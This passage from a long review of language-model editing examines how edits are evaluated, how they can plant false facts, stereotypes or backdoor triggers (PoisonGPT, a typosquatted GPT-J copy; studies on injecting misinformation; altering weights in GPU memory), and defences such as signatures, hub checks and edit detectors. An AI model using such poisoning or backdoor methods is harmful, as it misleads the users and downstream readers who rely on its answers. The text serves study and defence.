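|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
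| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini judges the answer as right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

ROME loses 43 points in all, more than half of them at the last step. But the loss at each step depends on the order of the steps. Without the instruction, letting the model decide where to stop cut fine-tuning's score from 100 to 20 per cent, because the instruction also helps the model end its answer.

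The last row may not be the fairest measure. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that most target answers are shorter than five tokens, while evaluations of this kind often let the model write up to 512. Yang and colleagues found that some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it, which would still inform a reader, but others went on to contradict themselves. Llama 3 8B is also a base model, and base models tend to keep writing after they answer, even without an edit. Its unedited answers to questions it could already answer would therefore be a useful control. For ROME, probably between 56 and 78 per cent of edits would be useful to a reader.

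The study's best-known figure is the 38.5 per cent average success rate in realistic use on the chat version of Llama 2, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual tests. GRACE and WISE, at 1 and 22 per cent, lower that average; the four methods that change the weights averaged 52 per cent. ROME and MEMIT also did much better on CounterFact, where about 88 per cent of their edits to Llama 3 8B still worked in the realistic test. The usual tests clearly inflate success rates, but single edits with these methods often work.

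### Specificity on a few chosen neighbours

Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that a specificity test can miss even a model's collapse. After an edit that changed the maker of a program called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL kept its answer to the unrelated test question and so got a perfect specificity score, but it had collapsed, with a perplexity of 6,275. An edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto got a specificity score of zero but left perplexity unchanged at 68.

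Specificity is still useful, because it and perplexity catch different failures. The Vanderbilt edit may have damaged a neighbouring fact that perplexity could not detect. But developers are mistaken if they treat a few unchanged answers as evidence about the whole model.

Specificity scores also depend on the scoring rule. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) scored Llama 3 8B before any edit, using two rules on CounterFact prompts. The first rule gave 35.7 per cent on about half the prompts and 0 per cent on the rest, while the second gave 97.6 and 81.2 per cent. A specificity score therefore means little without the unedited model's score under the same rule.

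### Edits in sequence, with unaided answers

The failures are much worse when a developer keeps editing the same model. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time and then tested the model's unaided answers. Success averaged 9.3 per cent across methods and models. Fine-tuning reached 40.5 per cent, while the other methods averaged less than 3 per cent. But after fine-tuning, only 0.4 per cent of Llama 3 8B's answers to unrelated questions still passed.

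The usual tests gave some warning here, since ROME scored 3 to 11 per cent on them. MEMIT did better with larger batches, and best when it wrote all 1,000 facts at once, but no method exceeded 30 per cent at any batch size. In a smaller run of five batches of 20 facts, each new batch erased part of the earlier ones, and later batches were harder to write.

AlphaEdit was not among the methods in that study, and the evidence on how well its edited models write unaided is unsettled. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced its success and specificity scores but found that the edited models wrote incoherent text. For Llama 3 8B, they got a score of 3.4 on a measure of agreement with reference texts, where Fang and colleagues had reported 32.4. They traced part of the problem to a function in the published code that mishandles prompts of different lengths. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited model's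 text but not the edited model's. They could not tell whether the rest came from another fault in the code or from the edits. Until somebody settles this, AlphaEdit's high scores show that it changes which answer the model prefers, but not that the model can use the answer in a sentence.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

A model might also give the new answer without treating it as a fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine locate-then-edit methods, four datasets and two models. They used each method to edit 2,000 facts, for example changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not answer "English" when the prompt ends in "is not".

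On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new object for 95.6 per cent of the ordinary prompts and 73.1 per cent of the negated ones. The researchers then reversed the test by writing negated statements into the model. A model taught that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English should not say that it is, but after such edits the model gave the denied object for 83.0 per cent of the ordinary prompts.

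Liu and colleagues suspect that edits rely on shortcuts, much as a tiny change to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. The way these methods work suggests a simpler explanation. The key doesn't depend on the words after the subject, so "is" and "is not" retrieve the same edited value. Later layers would have to account for the "not".

Edited models sometimes appear to distinguish negated prompts from ordinary ones. On WikiCounterfact, the same model gave the new object for 65.4 per cent of the ordinary prompts but only 4.2 per cent of the negated ones, and the other eight methods showed a similar gap. The paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is therefore too strong.

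The main results also lack a baseline from the original model. Before the edit, when the model still has French as Darrieux's mother tongue, "English" is already a reasonable completion of the negated sentence. Some of the 73.1 per cent may therefore have nothing to do with editing. Running the same prompts on the unedited model would show how much.

In a second test, the researchers asked the edited model whether the new statement was true or false. A fully successful edit would always produce the answer "true". On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new object for 86.0 per cent of AlphaEdit's edits but answered "true" for only 31.2 per cent. For MEMIT, the figures were 93.4 and 37.3 per cent. On zsRE, all nine methods scored between 45 and 56 per cent, about what guessing would give.

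This test also needs a baseline, since a model may reject true statements for reasons unrelated to the edit. But a model that gives the new fact when asked and then calls it false is of little use for checking facts.

### What later methods and tests changed

Several tests from 2026 no longer use teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats unaided generation as a core measure. Some tests still fix the answer's length. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lets the model write its own answer, but only as many tokens as the longer of the old and new objects, so a model that gives the right name and then contradicts it would still pass.

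Newer methods have made long runs of edits safer. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) introduces RLSEdit, which penalises deviation from the original weights, and reports stable results through 10,000 edits on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. RLSEdit also preserved general ability better than earlier methods on tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and coding. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

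New methods can make an edit hold on the original prompt without much loss of general ability, but a user who rewords the question may still get a different answer about half the time. *KLOD* (2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and tested 500 of them without teacher forcing. The three edited models that did best on the original prompts all scored above 99 per cent there, but answered only 48 to 56 per cent of the paraphrases correctly. Of the three, the one that did worst on paraphrases kept nearly all of its general ability, scoring 60.8 compared with 62.1 before editing, while the other two fell to about 42.

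### Methods that leave the weights alone

Add-on memories such as GRACE and WISE avoid some of these failures but have others that are severe. After 1,000 edits, GRACE left every tested answer to unrelated questions unchanged in all three of Yang and colleagues' models, but it gave the new answer in only about 2 per cent of unaided tests. It retrieves a stored fact only when the prompt closely resembles the one used for the edit, so even adding an instruction can make it fail. WISE succeeded in 6 to 20 per cent of cases, but its scores on unrelated questions fell below 20 per cent.

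*HoReN* (2026) presents a newer memory designed for large numbers of edits. Its test has the model continue from its own words, which is an improvement, but cuts off the output at the length of the target answer. This leaves out the text after the answer, where much of the harm from GRACE and WISE appeared.

Retrieved documents can't cause collapse or build up damage in the weights, since they change only the prompt. Yang and colleagues did not test retrieval, though they say it may do better at answering questions. In the biography experiments, putting the new fact in the prompt left the model almost as accurate on other facts as before. The system can still fetch the wrong document, or the model can ignore the right one, but anyone who doubts the answer can check which documents the model was given.

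For some tasks, an outside check is simpler than either. Liu and colleagues compared BOUND with a procedure that looks up each recommended package in the public index, reports the invalid names to the model and has it try again, up to five times. With that procedure, about 29 per cent of the names were still invented, compared with 9 per cent after BOUND. An installer that refuses any name missing from the index would block all of these without changing the model, but it would not block an invented name that an attacker has since registered. An edit like BOUND could help there by making the model less likely to suggest the name.

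## PoisonGPT: a false fact hidden in a shared model

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security edited a copy of GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the copy to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that builds a history chatbot on such a model and passes the error on to its students.

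Mithril planted the false fact in a copy of GPT-J with a single ROME edit. It published the copy under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI, the research group that developed GPT-J. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the real name, so the disguise could fool only people who mistyped or misread it, as Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the fake page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not mention the false fact. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's rules. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. There is no sign that the model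 misled anyone.

Mithril also used the article to promote AICert, a tool it was developing to prove which data and code produced a given model, and invited readers to join the waiting list. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement, but she agreed that the usual ways of examining a model can miss important behaviour.

### Why the benchmark could not reveal the edit

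Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on one benchmark, ToxiGen, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent. ToxiGen measures how well a model separates hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. The result is evidence that the edit had not broken the model, as some ROME edits do, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the model's knowledge of history, because ToxiGen doesn't test facts such as who landed on the moon.

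A general knowledge test would hardly have been better at detecting the edit. If one of its 10,000 questions were about the moon landing, the edit would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. A random spot check would almost certainly miss the edit too.

Huynh and Hardouin also claim that the model stays accurate on every prompt except the target. They support this with the ToxiGen score and one correct answer in a demonstration chat. No outside group seems to have retested PoisonGPT. The claim is doubtful because the biography experiments found that other ROME edits to GPT-J affected more than their targets.

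The subject of the edit was a description, "first man who landed on the moon". Similar descriptions, such as "second man who landed on the moon", probably have similar keys, so under ROME's formula they may have received a large share of the edit. "Neil Armstrong" has a different key, so the edited model may still have described him as the first man on the moon when asked about him by name. Asking both "Who was the first man on the moon?" and "Who was Neil Armstrong?" could have exposed the edit within a minute, but only to someone who already suspected this fact.

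### Common and specialist falsehoods

PoisonGPT planted one false fact in one old model, which is weak evidence of a general threat. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested such attacks on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024, published at AAAI in 2026). They used ROME, fine-tuned a single layer, or put the false statement in the prompt without changing the weights. Some falsehoods concerned everyday matters, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others used specialist terms from five sciences, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination" (osteoblasts are cells that build bone, and myelination is the coating of nerve fibres).

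The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the false answer after a ROME edit. The "other name" questions use a different name for the subject, for example asking what "immunizations" contain instead of what "vaccines" contain.

| Model | Common, direct question | Common, other name | Specialist, direct question | Specialist, other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 72 | 52 | 29 |
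| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85 | 55 | 83 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73 | 53 | 58 | 13 |
| Alpaca 7B | 45 | 23 | 53 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75 | 49 | 80 | 13 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common falsehoods are easier to plant. With ROME, this is clear only when questions use another name for the subject. On those questions, edits succeeded on average 50 per cent of the time for common falsehoods and 16 per cent for specialist ones. On direct questions the averages were 74 and 65 per cent, and edits to Alpaca and Vicuna succeeded more often with specialist falsehoods. The larger gap when the name changes may arise because the models link "immunizations" closely to "vaccines" but have weaker links between rare technical terms. If so, a planted specialist error would come up in fewer conversations, though fewer readers could recognise it.

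Before the edits, Llama 3 gave the common false answer to 1 per cent of the direct questions and 10 per cent of the paraphrases. The scores on paraphrases deserve less weight because one paraphrase asks what people claim vaccines contain, and "microchips" is arguably a correct answer to that.

Putting the false statement in the prompt worked best on most models, with success rates of 76 to 99 per cent for common falsehoods. But for this the attacker has to control the prompt, and someone who only shares a model file usually can't.

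### One biased sentence and its wider effects

The researchers also planted stereotypes, such as "Poor performer in math is female". They then described a girl and a boy who had just joined a maths class and asked for the gender of the poor performer, which the description didn't reveal. After ROME edits, Llama 3 gave the stereotyped answer to 92 per cent of the gender questions, up from 44 per cent, and to all of the race questions, up from 15 per cent. The scores move in steps of about 4 points, so each test apparently had only about 25 questions.

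More surprisingly, planting one biased sentence in a model also affected its answers on other subjects. Chen and colleagues measured this with BBQ, a set of questions about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. One question describes a man and a woman who were late for a board meeting and asks the secretary's gender. They counted "unknown" as unbiased and any definite choice as biased. They planted five sentences for each kind of bias, one at a time, and averaged the results. When they used ROME to plant a sentence about gender in Llama 3, the bias score rose for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning also raised bias scores across categories, while putting the sentence in the prompt had much less effect.

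Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic loss of fairness, but the model may only have learned to guess. Each edit replaces the answer "unknown" with a definite one, such as "female". A model that guesses instead of answering "unknown" would get a higher bias score in every category, even if its guesses favoured no group. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how often the definite answers match the stereotype. Edits that plant the opposite stereotype would be a good control. If "Poor performer in math is male" raised the bias scores as much, guessing would be the more likely cause.

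An auditor would still be right to worry about either change, and could find it by running BBQ before and after. The more general tests hardly moved. These are Llama 3's scores in per cent, with the edited scores averaged over five edits:

| Test | No edit | ROME, misinformation | ROME, bias | ROME, correcting an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.4 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 59.9 |
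| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 35.8 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 84.8 |

The mathematics score is surprisingly high for a model of this size, so the scoring may have been lenient. The largest drop, on BoolQ, came from edits that corrected errors. These tests therefore can't distinguish harmful edits from helpful ones, as expected, because both use the same method and differ only in whether the new fact is true.

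### Malicious edits and reasoning in several steps

A planted fact does more damage if the model also draws conclusions from it. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used existing datasets of false statements, stereotypes and unsafe answers, including MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts.

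ROME planted single facts in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, but the models rarely drew the conclusions that follow from them. Llama 3 gave all the planted MQuAKE facts when asked directly, but the share of chained questions it answered in line with them rose only from 15.6 to 21.0 per cent. The gains were smaller for Mistral (21.5 to 24.3) and Qwen (16.7 to 18.3). In Mao and colleagues' results, ROME and MEMIT reliably produce a wrong answer to the direct question but raise the share of matching answers to questions that build on it by only a few points. For these two methods, that does not support their claim that malicious editing reliably produces wrong reasoning. This limits what an attacker can achieve with one edit and leaves contradictions that an alert user could find.

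Realistic changes seemed to affect more of the model's answers. When the new facts came from real events instead of invented ones, Llama 3's answers matched them on 45.6 per cent of the chained questions. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that edits work better when the change is plausible. But Llama 3's training data may already have covered some of these events, and the comparison doesn't include the model's score before the edits.

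The edits were also less contained than Huynh and Hardouin's claim suggests. Locality after ROME was 42 per cent for Llama 3, 41 per cent for Qwen and 50 per cent for Mistral, so about half to three fifths of the tested answers outside the edit's scope did not hold. Many of the false statements came from RippleEdits, which tests facts close to the edited one, so distant facts probably did better. Llama 3's BoolQ score fell by only about 1 point, from 62.2 to 61.1. An edit that barely changes a general benchmark score can therefore still be easy to detect by testing related facts.

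Two of the study's results are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated more than 90 per cent of the false facts, but Mao and colleagues had put those facts in the prompt and had not changed either model's weights, so the result shows that strong models tend to follow the text they receive. The general scores after bias edits are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, including the standard deviations, although the scores before editing differ. The scores after editing should therefore not count as a second measurement.

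### The case that editing suits misuse

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, argue that editing is attractive to attackers for four reasons. The tools are free and come with worked examples, so an attacker needs little skill. Editing also takes little computing time. Once trained, MEND's editing network changes ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170. The edits are effective too. In one test of GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 99.8 per cent on direct prompts and 88.1 per cent on paraphrases. Finally, the edits are hard to notice because they leave most other answers alone and don't slow the model down.

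The first two reasons are well supported. The usual tests supply part of the answer, so they overstate how well edits work in free conversation. How well an edit stays hidden depends on which questions people ask, as the locality scores show.

Youssef and colleagues also describe a more convincing attack than PoisonGPT. An attacker fine-tunes a model to summarise news, adds a few political falsehoods and publishes it as an improved summariser. The model does summarise better, so users have a reason to choose it over the original. They also expect its weights to differ from the original's, so a difference doesn't make them suspicious. Hubs don't verify that the training a publisher describes is the only change made to a model.

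Besides planting falsehoods and bias, attackers can use edits to weaken a model's refusals or install a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model approves any loan application containing the phrase. A backdoor is harder to find than PoisonGPT's false fact, because even a question about the affected topic gets a normal answer unless it includes the trigger.

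One of the three objections the paper answers is that editing damages models so badly that nobody would use them. Youssef and colleagues reply that better code has fixed many of the collapses and that most side effects have appeared only with locate-then-edit methods. The second point is weak, because fine-tuning and add-on memories have also damaged models in other experiments. A better reply is that an attacker can make several edited copies, test them and publish the one with the fewest visible faults, so the average side effects of editing overstate what a victim would notice.

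Another objection is that most people use commercial chatbots whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that a developer's employee could edit a commercial model. They consider indirect users the most vulnerable. These include readers of an article written with an edited model, who may not know that a model was involved. This judgement seems right, though it isn't based on measurements.

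The last objection is that models already make false and biased statements, so editing adds nothing new. Youssef and colleagues rightly reply that an edit can target one chosen fact, and may therefore escape methods that look for broad patterns of error. But ordinary errors also help an attacker, because someone who sees a wrong answer has no particular reason to suspect tampering. In an example of such errors, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put recent false claims to several chatbots and found that Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT all described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

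### Easier ways to spread a falsehood

An attacker who wants to mislead many people has easier options than editing weights. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and the reporter who wrote *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* used a single blog post to change what chatbots told other people. In a similar story from The Register, summarized by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, someone registered a 12-dollar domain and made one edit to Wikipedia, which led several chatbots to report a nonexistent champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!. Neither trick required access to a model, and both reached products that people already used, whereas PoisonGPT started without users and was downloaded about 40 times.

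Planting a false claim on the web is harder for some subjects. A claim about the first moon landing, for example, would have to compete with a vast number of accurate pages. An edit to the model doesn't face that competition, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, edits worked well on everyday knowledge. An edit also keeps working when the model runs offline, and it leaves no web page that a reader could check or a site owner could correct.

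Editing therefore makes most sense against a known target, such as a newsroom or a hospital that runs its own copy of an open model. It is a poor way to spread mass misinformation unless the attacker can get the edited model into a widely used product. The risk to known targets is narrower than the one Huynh and Hardouin warn of, that edited models could shake "entire democracies", but a chatbot company's security does the least to protect the people exposed to it.

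### What hashes and signatures prove

A file hash is the simplest defence. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. This check would have exposed PoisonGPT, which was presented as GPT-J, because its hash would not have matched that of EleutherAI's file. But the user needs to get the correct hash from a source the attacker doesn't control, because the attacker can post the altered file's hash on the same fake page as the model.

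Digital signatures address this by tying the hash to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) has published a standard format for signing models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and NVIDIA uses the format to sign the models it publishes. Publishers can also sign through Sigstore, a service that records each signature in a public log.

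According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a successful check shows that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and that the model has not changed since that party signed it. It doesn't show that the model's facts are right, because the signature is valid even if the publisher edited the model before signing it or unknowingly started from an edited one.

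Mithril could also have signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and the check would have correctly confirmed that the file came from EleuterAI. The signing format lets publishers issue their own certificates. Signing stops impersonation only if the user, or software acting for the user, knows which identity to expect. OpenSSF describes a trial on the model-sharing site Kaggle that tied each model to its author's account, so users no longer had to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. This would have exposed Mithril's impersonation, but it would not help with the news summariser, whose publisher may have a genuine account.

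### Records of changes and checks by hubs

A record of changes would show how each signed version of a model was made. The OpenSSF signature format can include details such as training settings, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes working towards tamper-proof records of these changes. Such records would be particularly useful if a model gave a planted answer, because investigators could test each signed version to find where the answer first appeared, then ask whoever signed that version.

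Tamper-proof records can still be false. A signature on the statement "we trained this model on news articles" proves who made the statement, but it doesn't prove that they did nothing else to the model. Youssef and colleagues suggest that hubs award badges to publishers who declare their edits. This could help honest developers, and users would know which facts to retest, but an attacker would not declare any edits.

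AICert was meant to close this gap with cryptographic proof that a particular dataset and program had produced the weights. Repeating the training to check is impractical because it costs too much and, as Huynh and Hardouin point out, small random differences in hardware and software give different weights each time. A working proof of this kind would reveal an edit made after training, but not falsehoods that were already in the training data.

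Hubs could also test models before publishing them. Huynh and Hardouin doubt that this would work, because a strict test would reject healthy models and a loose one would admit edited ones. A fixed set of public questions is also weak because an attacker can run it before uploading. Comparing each upload with the model it is supposedly based on would be more useful. For a supposed exact copy like PoisonGPT, any difference is a warning sign. For a fine-tuned model, the hub would have to distinguish a planted edit from legitimate changes, perhaps with methods that detect edits from internal signals or reconstruct them from the weights.

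Youssef and colleagues also propose models that break when anyone edits them without a private key, though they expect these to be hard to build. Such models would protect users even if hubs checked nothing, but they would also stop owners of open models from correcting errors themselves.

### Changes after the check

Checking a model's signature at download does not detect changes made afterward. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), a malicious web page could reach the model server on a user's machine and alter the model an agent was using.

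An attacker may not need to change the stored file. To run a model, a computer copies its weights into memory, usually on a graphics processor. As International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reported in October, the security company Eclypsium found that a component with enough privileges can alter the weights in memory after the usual checks have finished. The running model then gives different answers, even though the file on disk, its hash and its signature are still correct.

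The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two demonstrations. In one, Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered a model's weights to raise the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home. Eclypsium claims that the attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. NVIDIA, whose hardware the researchers used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

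Both companies have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium sells monitoring for AI hardware and NVIDIA sells the hardware. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. The attack requires privileged access to the machine, and an intruder with that access could often rewrite the answers directly. Altering the weights in memory may be harder to trace, because the model itself produces the false answer and restarting it from the signed file removes the evidence.

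Some attacks on memory need less access but are much less precise. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes flipping a single bit of a model's weight by causing electrical interference in a graphics card's memory. The researchers targeted the exponent, which sets the size of the number. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's top bit can make a weight 65,536 times larger. A change like this can wreck a model, but it is a poor way to plant one believable falsehood.

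One possible defence is to keep checking the weights while the model runs. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the checks on the graphics processor so they can keep pace even with models larger than 100 gigabytes. Another possible defence is hardware that shields a running program from the machine's administrators. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks and a malicious software image supplied by the model's provider among the threats its version does not cover. Such hardware protects the weights as supplied, including any false fact the provider has planted in them.

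### EU duties on people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained the model and publishing a summary of the training data. Whether these duties apply to someone who modifies another company's model depends mainly on how much computation the modification uses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

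This threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it set 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third threshold to identify such a change. If modifiers cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

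A small edit falls far below any of these thresholds. An edit that takes ten minutes on a processor running at 10¹⁵ operations per second uses 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A threshold of a third of 10²³ is about 55,000 times as many, so even thousands of such edits at once would normally stay below it. The number of operations measures how much computation a change took, which has little to do with how many answers it alters or how much those answers matter.

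A second reason PoisonGPT would probably have fallen outside these rules is that even the original model, GPT-J, took too little computation to train. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, so its training took about 1.4 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token.

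Other parts of the Act may still apply to products built on an edited model. Youssef and colleagues point to Article 15, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, to take measures against malicious alteration. A company that supplies such a system to a bank might therefore have to guard against an edited model, while the person who uploaded the model would have no duty under the general-purpose rules to disclose the edit. Even modifiers above the threshold have to document only their own changes and the new training data.

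## Telling an edited answer from an original one

Hashes and signatures can show that a model file is the one its publisher released, but they don't help someone who already has the model and doubts one of its answers. *Has this Fact been Edited?* treats this problem as a classification task. A detector takes signals the model produces while answering a question about one fact, and classifies the answer as coming from the original training or a later edit, not as true or false. The detector scored 98 per cent on ROME edits in the best case but far lower on edits by MEND and MALMEN. Even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms if somebody ran it on every fact stored in a model.

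### Why edited facts get unusually high probabilities

Detection is possible largely because editing methods push the new answer further than they need to. In their search for a value that produces the new object, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(new object | xⱼ + p)

where p is the prompt and xⱼ is one of N random openings placed before it. The new object becomes the model's top answer once its probability exceeds that of every other token, which may happen at 0.4 or lower. But L keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so the search carries on well past that point.

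*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) reports that edited facts get higher probabilities than facts learned in training. The original Llama 3 8B gave facts it had learned in training an average probability of 0.49. Edited facts averaged 0.75 with AlphaEdit, 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with a version of ROME that writes facts in batches.

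The new object also appears in answers where it can't belong. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, give the example of an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. Asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs". Across many such two-step questions, the new object's probability in GPT-J rose from 0.27 per cent before editing to 41 per cent after a ROME edit. On other questions about the edited subject, such as when Microsoft was founded, it rose from 0.6 to 54 per cent. A user who asks for a date and gets a person's name therefore has good reason to suspect an edit, even without a classifier.

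*One Mask to Rule Them All* traces the high probabilities to an amplified signal at the edited layer, which draws too much attention from later layers. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made this signal 35 times as strong as normal. The answer's average probability was 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for the edited ones. ROME and MEMIT edits produce this pattern regardless of the fact, which may be why a classifier can learn to recognise them from few examples. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.2, where the average rose about eightfold but stayed below 0.001. That is suspiciously low for facts the model should know, so the measurement may have missed the tokens the model would write.

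The overconfidence is also avoidable. Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new object was the top answer to every prompt. On Llama 3, this lowered the average probability of facts edited with AlphaEdit from 0.75 to 0.33, below that of ordinary facts. The edits also lasted better, with a success score of 88 per cent instead of 73 after 10,000 edits. Developers therefore have a good reason to stop early even if they aren't trying to hide edits, and an attacker who does the same also makes the edit less conspicuous. A detector trained on overconfident edits might miss these edits, though one trained on early-stopped edits might find some other trace.

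### The detector and its training data

*Has this Fact been Edited?* studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J after editing with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. For each combination of model and method, it tries 1,000 edits from zsRE and 1,000 from CounterFact. It assumes that an auditor wouldn't know the wording used for an edit, so it tests only with paraphrases and keeps only the edits that worked on them. Between 127 and 878 edits remained in each case.

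The detector uses two signals. One is the model's internal state after the last layer at the prompt's last token, which combines information about the subject and the relation. The other is the list of the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The detector classifies answers from these signals with AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that combines many small decision trees, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. It was trained on 126 examples, half of them edited. More data added little; with MEMIT edits to GPT-J, for example, 50 examples worked nearly as well as 300.

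As a check, the researchers trained the same classifier on signals from the models before any facts had been edited. It did no better than chance, so the detector wasn't simply recognising which facts they had chosen to edit.

They report results as F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged facts that really were edited, and recall, R, is the share of edited facts that the detector flagged. Then

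F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE, precision was 98.6 per cent and recall 97.4, which gives an F1 of 98.0. These are the scores in per cent with both signals:

| Method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

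Half the test facts were edited, so a detector that flagged every fact would have an F1 of 66.7, with 50 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall, without telling edited facts from original ones. On CounterFact, both MEND scores are below that figure, and MALMEN's scores lie on either side of it.

MEND edits are hard to detect because MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, and MALMEN edits are hard to detect because MALMEN raises the probabilities of edited facts only slightly. For MALMEN edits from zsRE, the internal state alone was useless. For MEND edits on CounterFact, the detector did better without the internal state, reaching an F1 of 76.5 on GPT-J. It flagged almost all the edited facts, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55 per cent of the unedited ones.

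Choosing a better layer might make it easier to detect edits made with locate-then-edit methods. An edit becomes detectable in the model's internal state at or soon after the edited layer, and the state is most informative before the last layer. In a test with a simpler classifier, using GPT-J's second-to-last layer instead of its last raised the F1 for detecting ROME edits from 85 to 90.

### Other models, other facts and shared answers

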